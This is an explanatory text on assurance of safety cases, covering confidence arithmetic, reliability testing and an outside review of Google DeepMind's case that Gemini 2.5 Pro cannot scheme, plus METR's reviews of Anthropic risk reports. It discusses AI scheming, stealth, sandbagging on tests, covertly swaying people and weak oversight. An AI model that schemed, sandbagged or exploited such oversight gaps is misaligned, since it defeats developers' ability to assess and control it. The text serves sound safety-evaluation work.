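A case can be less certain than any of its parts, even when each part is well supported. Suppose reviewers are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 confident in three claims that together imply the top claim. Their doubts of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 add up to 0.06. The chance that at least one claim is false cannot be more than this sum, so confidence in the top claim should be at least 0.94. Multiplying the three confidences gives almost the same result, 0.941, but is only valid if the claims are independent, which adding the doubts does not require.

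The sum of doubts becomes uninformative in a large case. If 100 claims each have a confidence of 0.99, their doubts add up to 1 and the guaranteed confidence is zero. Deleting part of the argument also increases the guaranteed confidence, because there are fewer doubts to add. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the method for general use.

Their new method combines confidence in subclaims differently depending on why a step has several. If testing and an automated analysis of the code are independent ways of finding the same faults, the method multiplies the doubts about each. Doubts of 5% and 10% leave 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5%. If the subclaims deal with separate hazards, the method averages the confidence in them, weighted by the importance of each hazard. In either case, it then multiplies the result by confidence in the side claim. If reviewers are only 90% sure that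 testing and analysis are independent and sufficient, the 99.5% falls to about 90%.

The choice of formula can greatly change the overall confidence. In one of their examples, the same three confidences, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, give 0.55 by the sum of doubts and 0.997 by the product of doubts. A manufacturer could choose the second formula to get the answer it wanted, so a regulator should ask why it chose that formula. For the pump's main step, the sum of doubts is safer because the argument needs every subclaim.

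Other researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them for NASA and found that nine gave implausible results in some examples. Where possible, they built these examples by slightly changing ones the methods' inventors had published. In one, a system counts as safe if engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. Cutting confidence in the completeness of the list from 85% to 0.01% reduced confidence in safety only from 89.5% to 86.4%. In other examples, the calculated confidence stayed high when 19 subclaims were strong and one was very weak.

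Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods rely on one calculation both to check the logic and to measure confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby check the logic first, so a case with only 0.01% confidence in a side claim would fail before anyone did the calculation. Their formula would also have given 0.009% for that example, which is more plausible than 86.4%.

This answers the extreme examples well but the moderate ones less well. Graydon and Holloway also object that results can depend on how an author divides up the claims. Averaging subclaims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because confidence in each smaller claim should change when the evidence is divided. Their reply relies on the people making the estimates noticing this. Graydon and Holloway want controlled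 experiments or historical studies, and a reply to their counterexamples provides neither.

People can misuse words as well as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, and that managers relied on numerical estimates of risk before the Challenger disaster despite engineers' concerns about the seals. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using their own figures mainly to compare arguments and find weak parts. Research on calculating confidence continues. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) represents confidence as a combination of belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

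### How much testing can show

A developer might hope to avoid these difficulties by testing the top claim directly. If overdoses occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

For the pump's claim, this gives the 300,000 hours without an overdose mentioned earlier. The manufacturer could reach that total by running 300 pumps for six weeks, if the test conditions resemble those on a ward. One overdose in that time would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the manufacturer would then need about 474,000 hours in total.

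After a manufacturer fixes the cause of a failure, it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the past successes in the record, and to assume that the fix made no difference, than to discard the old results and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing this.

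Direct testing cannot feasibly establish the most demanding safety claims. Critical failures of an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, without other information, *n* hours with no failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n* hours with none. Even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or around 115,000 years.

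Regulators approve airliners anyway, because they have other reasons to think that the design is good. Let *p* be the probability that a system has no critical faults, and *f* the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. Then the probability that it survives *n* flights is

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first does not. If the safety case justifies 90% confidence that there are no critical faults, there is at least a 90% chance of no critical failure, however long the fleet flies. Tests and early flights help with the remaining 10%, because a system with a high *f* would probably fail during them. Operators can begin with a few aircraft and add more as the growing record of safe flights justifies it.

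### The chance that the argument is wrong

A 10% chance of a serious mistake can still dominate the risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified aircraft types have at most the claimed accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight, and that the other 10% have a rate of 10⁻². A passenger who does not know which kind they are boarding faces a risk of up to

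0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

This is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the types for which the claim is false. Making the good types ten times safer would hardly change the result.

The numbers are illustrative, but approved claims sometimes turn out to be false. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 MAX. Rushby adds that, as far as anyone knows, the aircraft's flight-control software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. A sound argument that the software was correct would therefore not have prevented the crashes.

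Strigini suggests adding a more modest backup claim, for example that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the main argument is wrong. If the backup claim is certain, the passenger's risk falls from about 10⁻³ to about 10⁻⁵. This explains why regulators like to see evidence that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain.

Safe operation also lowers the estimated risk, but more slowly when the bad types are only moderately unsafe. A type with an accident rate of 10⁻² per flight would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 flights. If all the bad types had that rate, the estimated risk in Strigini's example would fall to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ after 1,000 safe flights, close to the original claim. If their rate were 10⁻⁴, a bad type would survive 1,000 flights about 90% of the time, and the estimate would still be about 90 times the claimed rate.

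The same calculation applies to the pump. Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that it causes one overdose in 100,000 hours, and think it causes five if they are wrong. The expected rate is 1.4 in 100,000 hours, which is above the limit. To reduce it, the manufacturer could strengthen the argument or make the pump less dangerous if the argument fails.

It is difficult to decide whether the chance of a mistake is 1%, 10% or 30%. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, recommend studying how often approved claims of each kind have proved wrong. A manufacturer could similarly check how many hazards its previous analyses missed.

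### Objections nobody has raised

Some of those mistakes will come from objections that never occurred to anyone. The philosopher Kyle Stanford describes the equivalent problem for science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the serious ones. Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls these unconceived alternatives and concludes that some of today's best theories probably have them too.

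Eliminative argumentation about safety depends on the same kind of list. But a pump is a limited device that works by familiar physics, so its engineers have a better chance of listing the possibilities than a physicist looking for a fundamental theory has. Somebody else, such as the nurse, will have thought of many of the objections the engineers miss, though with a new kind of system there may be no such person to ask.

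Reviewers can estimate how many objections they have missed by using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. The fraction of marked fish in a second catch suggests how much of the population was in the first. Software engineers have used this method to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

Suppose two reviewers search the pump case separately. One finds 20 defeaters and the other 15, with 10 in common. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If the first found two thirds of all the defeaters, there are

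20 × 15 / 10 = 30

in total. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is rough with such small numbers. If they had shared only 8 defeaters, it would be about 38.

The method assumes that the reviewers search independently and that a defeater found by one is no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. The second assumption is doubtful because some defeaters are more obvious than others. Suppose there are 60, of which 20 are obvious and 40 are subtle. The first reviewer finds 16 obvious and 4 subtle ones, and the second finds 12 and 3. Even if they search independently, we would expect them to share about 10. The estimate would again be 30, but 35 defeaters would remain unfound instead of 5. The estimate can also be too high, for example when a nurse and a programmer notice such different things that they share very few defeaters.

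The reviewers must also search for defeaters before they see each other's lists. The review of the Large Hadron Collider's safety case did not meet this condition, because CERN's experts were checking defeaters the team had already found.

A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking for defeaters, but stopping because of a low one is risky, since reviewers with similar backgrounds can miss the same defeaters. If two engineers with the same training both find the same 20 defeaters, the formula gives a total of exactly 20, even if neither has seen the pump used on a ward.

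## An outside review of a frontier AI safety case, step by step

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier language model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The case, part of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Mary Phuong and colleagues, argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Nearly a year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, a team from outside the company, published a detailed review using the Assurance 2.0 method, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

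### The argument about Gemini

Researchers call a model misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers intended. Google DeepMind does not try to prove that Gemini is aligned, which would be harder. It argues that even a misaligned Gemini would lack the abilities it needed to cause severe harm. Two abilities matter:

- **Stealth** is the ability to pursue an aim without the people in charge noticing.
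- **Situational awareness** is knowledge of one's own circumstances, such as being a language model that a company is testing, and the ability to use that knowledge.

Write H for "the model can cause severe harm", S for "it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans" and A for "it has at least basic situational awareness". The argument is then

H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

Therefore ¬H.

This is valid, because the second line denies that the model has both abilities and the first says that it would need both.

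The first premise depends on a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind says that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. The second premise depends on 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, on which Gemini generally did poorly.

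The reviewers thought the argument was clearer than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. Google DeepMind had also made its tests public and listed some possible defeaters itself, which gave the reviewers something specific to criticise.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team worked from published documents.

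1. Each member read the case alone and wrote down their doubts.
2. The team worked out what the case covered and which decision it was meant to support, and checked the form of the argument.
3. They drew a model of the system and looked for routes to severe harm.
4. Two members took one branch of the argument each, listed defeaters for every part of it, and then criticised each other's lists.
5. Members searched for counterexamples, read the sources that the case cited, and weighed the test results.
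6. The team wrote counter-cases.

Many of the eventual findings had already come up in step 1. When the team reread those first notes at the end, they also found four significant doubts that the later steps had not developed. One was that the case is presented as an argument about inability but relies on human oversight, which makes it partly an argument about control. This doubt deserved more attention because how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. The case could therefore fail if a company relaxed its oversight, even with the same model.

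The team saved time by dividing the argument in step 4, but they then couldn't use that step's results to estimate how many defeaters they had missed. The capture-recapture method described in the previous section works only when people search the same material separately. The six first readings did overlap, so a record of who raised which doubt would have allowed a rough estimate.

### What the case covered

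The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers could not tell exactly what this meant. The paper does not define severe harm, and in another paper Google DeepMind leaves it to society to set the threshold. The reviewers therefore chose to count harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

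The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean use only within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also does not define the system. The reviewers modelled the system as 11 components, including the language model, its memory, the tools it can use, the software that monitors it and the people who approve its work. The tests mainly examined the language model by itself.

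It was also unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide about deploying Gemini or had published it as research. Gemini's model card, which summarizes the model, cites the case, but a later company policy calls this approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision and found important gaps. Those gaps are a good reason for a regulator not to base such a decision on the case, but they are a weaker criticism of a research paper, which could reasonably omit a hazard log or a formal assessment of the remaining risk.

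### Two accidents as counterexamples

The reviewers looked for cases that contradict the first premise and highlighted two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both changes got past the companies' controls without stealth, so the reviewers conclude that severe harm does not require it.

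Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's outage meets that threshold, but it might not meet Google DeepMind's description of severe harm as something that would "significantly harm humanity".

Both incidents were also accidents, whereas the argument is about an AI system that causes harm on purpose. But one of the claims supporting the first premise, that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", does not mention purpose. The CrowdStrike outage refutes this claim if it is read literally. Google DeepMind could reply that it meant people who are trying to cause harm, which fits the rest of its paper. The outage would then not be a counterexample, but it would still be some evidence against the claim, because ordinary controls let through a change that did great damage. However, one failure among a very large number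 of updates is little evidence of how often those controls would stop somebody who was trying to cause harm.

The accidents are stronger evidence against the top claim. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately left "by scheming" out of that claim because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm from any other cause. An accidental outage directly tests that assumption. In their own search for routes to harm, the reviewers found some that begin with an employee's mistake. They judged stealth and situational awareness helpful but not necessary for these routes.

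In Lakatos's terms, the accidents are at most local counterexamples. Neither involved Gemini, so neither contradicts the conclusion. They contradict a claim about people, and so undercut the step from that claim to the first premise. The reviewers present them as rebutting the premise itself, which isn't quite right because the premise is about AI systems. A global counterexample would require a model covered by the case to cause severe harm.

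Google DeepMind could respond by adding "by scheming" to the top claim, as the reviewers suggest. The argument was only ever about scheming, so this restriction would not be arbitrary. It would limit the claim to what the reasoning can support, like the conditions that Lakatos's teacher takes from the proof. Somebody would then need to make a separate case about accidents.

The claim about people also needs better evidence. Elsewhere the reviewers mention the trading scandal at the bank Société Générale, which is closer to scheming because a trader deliberately hid his positions. Even that example is not decisive, since the trader may have needed unusual skill to hide them. A study of many sabotage attempts, including failed ones, would be more informative than a few famous disasters.

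### Whether the "or" is a mistake

The reviewers object to the "or" in the second premise. The guidance they follow discourages arguments of this kind, because adequate confidence often requires both halves. They recommend changing "or" to "and", so that Google DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both abilities. They give two reasons:

- A model with stealth but no situational awareness could cause severe harm if somebody had already given it the information it needed.
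- A model with situational awareness but no stealth could do so if people were willing to go along with it.

Each of these describes a model that causes severe harm with only one of the two abilities. If such a model is possible, the first premise is false. The "or" is still correct, because if severe harm needs both abilities, lacking either one prevents it.

The recommended change is still useful, because it lets the argument work with a weaker first premise:

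H → (S ∨ A)

¬S ∧ ¬A

Therefore ¬H.

Under the revised premise, severe harm requires only one of the abilities, and neither of the reviewers' two examples contradicts this. An employee's mistake could still contradict it by causing severe harm through a model with neither ability. So changing the "or" answers only some of the objections to the first premise.

The new second premise is also harder to establish. Suppose we are 90% confident that Gemini lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and the two judgements are independent. We can then be 99% confident that it lacks at least one ability, but only 81% confident that it lacks both.

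The two judgements are probably not independent, so the "or" offers less protection than it seems to. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model might sandbag (deliberately do worse on a test than it could). If Gemini had done this throughout, both sets of results would be misleading. In the extreme case where the two judgements could only be wrong together, we would be just 90% confident that Gemini lacks at least one of the two abilities.

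### What the test results support

Two members of the team judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. They made the comparison behind Good's measure but gave their answers in words, because any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Gemini does poorly on the tests | Moderate support | Moderate support |
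| Gemini lacks the ability in real use | Weak support | Weak support |

The second row involves more than reading off a test score, because Google DeepMind compared Gemini's stealth with that of humans and had few human results, which varied a lot. Gemini might also have scored higher with better supporting software.

The support is weakest for the claims about real use, which the safety case depends on. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests measure whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. The other two each test one further ability, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail them because it gave up too soon or used its tools badly. Most of the tests take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over weeks of use.

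The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests provided substantial evidence. A third was a long strategic task that a model could fail just by planning badly. They are less consistent about the other two. In their detailed assessment, they take the results to show little either way about stealth, but in one of their counter-cases they count them as weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim. The assessment is the better guide, because a counter-case is meant to argue for one side.

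The two members found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the ratings directly useful. The team did not calculate confidence in the top claim because too many defeaters were still open. The calculation would have been demanding in any case. In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in the conclusion of a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks required 99.3% confidence in each part.

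### Three counter-cases

In their counter-cases, the reviewers argue that the safety case has not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini will cause severe harm. Each counter-case groups objections that would look minor if scattered through a list.

The first counter-case, about the tests, contains six arguments joined by "or", so it succeeds if any one of them holds. One is that Google DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging. Another is that the tests show how the model behaved, while the claim in the safety case is that the model lacks an ability, which it might have without using. A third is that a system capable of severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by observing behaviour alone.

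This last argument would apply to any set of behavioural tests on any model. A developer who accepts it needs a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of what happens inside the model. The argument about sandbagging is more specific, but the reviewers offer no evidence that Gemini sandbagged. Google DeepMind still has to address that possibility.

**The second counter-case is about human oversight.** Google DeepMind does not say who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or who could shut the system down. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about human employees, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They also cite Google DeepMind's own finding that current models could sway people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time. This seems the most damaging of the three, because the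 whole first branch of the argument depends on oversight and Google DeepMind gives almost no evidence for it.

**The third is about the company.** Testing a finished model does not show that the company controls later updates, has independent checks on its testing software, would resist commercial pressure, or employs competent safety staff. The reviewers think a failure in any of these areas is enough to undermine the case. Aviation, nuclear and medical regulators expect evidence about how a company works as well as about its product.

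Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a similar criticism of frontier AI safety cases in general. They say that developers justify a model once it is finished, by arguing that nobody has found it doing anything dangerous. By comparison, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests without a crash are only part of the evidence.

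They mainly propose that developers base a safety case on hazard and risk assessment, and maintain it from the start of development until the system goes out of use. The developer would identify events that could cause harm, remove or reduce each risk, and record the remaining risks and who has accepted them. The safety case would then explain that record. They sketch an example with two such events. In one, a model hides its misalignment, and in the other, a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each event has separate controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

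This would supply some of the missing evidence identified in the third counter-case. It would not show whether a particular model can scheme. The example is also based on published research rather than a real developer's records.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize an earlier paper's suggestion that regulators review "risk cases", which are similar to counter-cases, alongside safety cases. They reply that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, has considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. This objection is less of a problem for counter-cases, which respond to a particular safety case and so cannot replace it.

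### What Google DeepMind had conceded

The reviewers list 20 defeaters and say Google DeepMind had already noted 10 of them. For example, it had pointed out that AI systems may act faster than people and have more opportunities to cause harm, that companies may oversee them less closely to save money, and that its own tests may be too narrow. It had also said readers should take its human results "with a pinch of salt".

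So for half the list, the two sides agree on the weaknesses but not on what follows from them. Google DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company had accepted them as residual risks. But its paper does not justify accepting each one, as Assurance 2.0 requires, so a regulator cannot tell whether the company assessed a risk or only mentioned it.

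The other ten defeaters include some of the most serious, such as the breadth of the top claim, the lack of evidence about oversight, and the decision to test mainly the language model alone. Authors may overlook such objections because they already know what they meant. The review therefore found more than the developer had, but it does not show that Assurance 2.0 was the reason. Robin Bloomfield helped to create the method, and no second team reviewed the same case in another way.

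### What a second round would have needed

The reviewers describe their work as one round of what could be a longer exchange, but Google DeepMind seems not to have published a reply. They say that with closer contact, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing what Google DeepMind might have meant.

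Before a second round, Google DeepMind would need to say which decision the case supports, either narrow the top claim or argue for all of it, and describe the system and who would use it. It would also need evidence that oversight works in that setting, tests of the model with its tools and memory, a response to the concern about sandbagging, and reasons for accepting the remaining risks. It could keep some details confidential. The reviewers ask only that developers say when they withhold evidence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible.

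A reply should also specify when the case expires. Google DeepMind meant it to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. During such a period, developers try to improve their models' planning and understanding of their situation, because customers want these abilities. The case therefore depends on models lacking abilities that Google DeepMind is working to improve. The four months had passed long before the review appeared, so an exchange at this speed could not have informed a decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

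Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), who include some of the reviewers, take the argument further in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagine a robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent and starts from Google DeepMind's safety case. They examine the reasons for believing the company's argument, the doubts about it, and the risks that remain. They also add a register of what the decision-maker does not understand and whether each gap matters. A list of defeaters could easily omit these gaps, because not understanding part of a system is not an objection to any particular claim. They treat unease as a prompt to look for a defeater.

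### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In another series of exchanges, reviewers have had more contact with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has been reviewing the AI company Anthropic's arguments that its Claude models pose little risk of catastrophe. The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Some of these reviews have been repeated after the developer revised its report. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and sent METR an updated version on 3 March. METR (2026) published a review of each version, with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews, so readers can see which criticisms still applied after the changes.

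METR did the same in May for another Anthropic report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

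METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support inadequate after allowing for the changes Anthropic was expected to make.

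This result fits well with Aristotle's distinction between holding a wrong position and defending a position badly. But the distinction would not have helped anyone who had to decide on the day of release, because the evidence that persuaded METR did not exist yet.

The same pattern appeared again in October. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight claims to support the conclusion that misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Some are that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, others that severe misalignment is unlikely, and others that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Claim 7, that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, serves the same purpose as the side claim in the pump case.

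In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied much less on the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic gave several reasons for its conclusion, and the reviewers relied mostly on one, the limits of the model's abilities. Their agreement may therefore not extend to a more capable model, even if Anthropic trains and monitors it in the same way. The argument about Gemini has the same weakness, because it also depends on what a model cannot yet do.

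Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight", but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A team working from published documents, like the one that reviewed the Gemini case, could not have found this. In return for this access, Anthropic could veto the review. It did not redact anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, because readers may never learn of a review that a company has blocked.

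METR has also made its own assessments, which do not depend on a developer having first written a good argument. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies.

In November METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August report, this time with much more access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models available on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore accept a top claim and still find that an indicator attached to it requires action.

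Most readers cannot check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is close to what the reviewers of the Gemini case recommended. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to let a second group of reviewers see it.

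## Where the comparison with scientific falsification holds and where it fails

Bloomfield and colleagues compare defeaters with falsification in science, but the work they cite for the comparison, Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, is about mathematics. A mathematician can refute a conjecture about polyhedra by thinking of one that violates it, whereas a scientist has to observe something, and the observation may be mistaken.

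Reviewers of a safety case use both methods. In the invented pump case, anyone could have worked out on paper that a ten-second dose gives the sensor too little time, but a reviewer would have needed the hospital's records to discover the six overdoses. *Critical rationalism and engineering* (Staples, 2014) discusses a real example of each.

The first example is from computer security, where Bell and LaPadula published a mathematical definition of a secure system in 1973. In 1985 McLean described "System Z", which met the definition but would let any user open any file. Nobody had to build it to see the problem. Specialists argued about whether it was a genuine counterexample, and some tried to bar it as Delta barred the hollow cube. Eventually they reformulated the requirements.

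The second example took decades of flying. Engineers wanted aircraft that pilots would find easy to control, so they specified, among other things, limits on slow oscillations. A theoretical study of 1911 had dismissed fast oscillations as unimportant. New aircraft met the specification and still handled badly. In the 1930s researchers measured what pilots experienced, including the force on the stick, and found that the slow oscillations had little to do with what pilots felt. By 1943 the specification covered the fast oscillations instead.

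### Where the comparison holds

One failure can refute a general claim that no number of successes would prove. Staples writes the claims of engineering in roughly this form:

E(x, a) ∧ D(a) → R(x, a)

The claim is that whenever the operating conditions hold, every device that fits the design meets the requirement. A single device that fits the design but fails the requirement under those conditions makes the claim false.

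Sandom (2011) concludes in *Safety Assurance* that engineers should treat a safety claim as a tentative hypothesis until somebody has strongly challenged it. As an example, he cites Charles Perrow, who wrote that a storm could cut off a nuclear plant's power and disable its emergency generators. Sandom considers this an almost exact prediction of how the Fukushima reactors failed in 2011, though he admits to some hindsight.

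The comparison also holds for Duhem's difficulty, that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. Staples thinks the difficulty is greater in engineering, because the fault could be in more places.

| Where the fault lay | Example |
|---|---|
| The specification did not match what people needed | Some early speed controls for cars clamped the throttle, which kept a steady speed only on flat roads |
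| The design did not meet the requirement | Early encryption equipment gave off stray signals that revealed the original message |
| The builders departed from the design | Walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981 after builders replaced single rods with pairs, which doubled the load on some of the nuts |
| The workmanship or materials were faulty | King's Bridge in Melbourne failed in 1962 at joints that had cracked just after welding |

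When a prediction about a device fails, an engineer can often blame the way the device was assembled, an explanation that isn't available to an astronomer whose prediction about a planet fails. Investigators should therefore check that a pump on a hospital ward matches its drawings before they revise the theory behind it.

In both science and safety engineering, a test is more useful if a false claim would probably fail it. Engineers usually ask what evidence would show that a system has the properties it needs. In a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae suggested that they instead suppose the system lacks those properties and ask which tests would reveal the problem. Peter Bishop of Adelard agreed and added that a failed attempt to falsify a claim can increase confidence in it.

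The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed this idea into a theory of evidence, in which a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. By this standard, 10,000 hours without an overdose would be a very weak test of the pump's top claim, because a pump slightly worse than the limit would produce the same record about nine times in ten. The same pump would complete the 300,000 hours discussed earlier without an overdose only about one time in 20.

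Severe tests of low failure rates take a long time. IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Sandom cites a calculation that demonstrating even the standard's least demanding safety level by testing would take more than ten years of continuous operation, with no dangerous failures and no changes to the system. Engineers have to use professional judgement where testing can't provide the evidence.

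Finally, criticism can improve the thing criticised. Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to treat a potential defeater as a contribution to the case, much as Lakatos's teacher treats a counterexample. Staples makes a similar point about hardware by citing Ann Johnson's history of antilock brakes, in which failed designs were essential to the brakes' development because they led engineers to think about skidding in new ways.

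### Where it fails

A scientific refutation contradicts the theory, whereas most defeaters only leave a safety claim unsupported. This difference matters less than it seems, because a regulator is usually judging the argument. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish "the system is safe" from "the argument establishes that the system is safe". A defeater that leaves the first claim unsupported makes the second false for practical purposes. Staples points out that companies sometimes recall products that have never failed, and might never fail, because the original reason for thinking them safe turned out to be worthless. A physicist whose argument for a theory turned out to be worthless could keep the theory and look for a better argument.

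Safety claims are also narrower than scientific laws. The pump's top claim is about one model on general wards, and its author can reasonably restrict it further if the restriction is enforced. Some observations that count against a scientific law are therefore irrelevant to a safety claim. Mercury's orbit counted against Newton's theory, but engineers still use the theory to design machines. Popper said that most formulae used in engineering are known to be false. Staples prefers to call them approximations with a limited scope, so that Mercury's orbit is not a counterexample to the engineer's version. However, even a narrow claim covers pumps that nobody has made yet and patients who have not been admitted, so a future case can still refute it.

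A third difference is that an accident may not refute a claim about a rate. If the pump causes overdoses at exactly the permitted rate, the probability of at least one in 10,000 hours of use is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. At five times that rate, it is 39%. An overdose in the first 10,000 hours is therefore some evidence against the top claim but does not refute it. Scientists have the same problem with statistical theories, so both fields need a rule for when to reject a claim. A single accident can still refute other parts of the case, such as "no motor, no flow".

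The event that refutes a safety case may also be the harm that the case was meant to prevent. Scientists occasionally face this problem too. Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, mentions the first man-made nuclear reactor, which physicists assembled under a sports stand in Chicago. They had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction before they started it, because an error might have destroyed the city. There is usually a safer way to test. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, remarks that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies need not jump out of a tenth-storey window. Engineers can likewise try to break a pump on a bench, provided that the conditions there are similar enough to those on a hospital ward.

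Regulators have to decide by a certain date, whereas Lakatos judged research programmes with hindsight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. Copernicus published in 1543, and astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838. They were right to keep the theory, but no regulator could leave an objection open that long. Staples thinks we should judge an assurance by the knowledge available at the time. On this view, neither a later accident nor years without one proves whether the approval was reasonable. Regulators can reduce the harm from a mistake by approving a system for a short period or for a few hospitals, which makes their decision more like a scientist's provisional acceptance of a theory.

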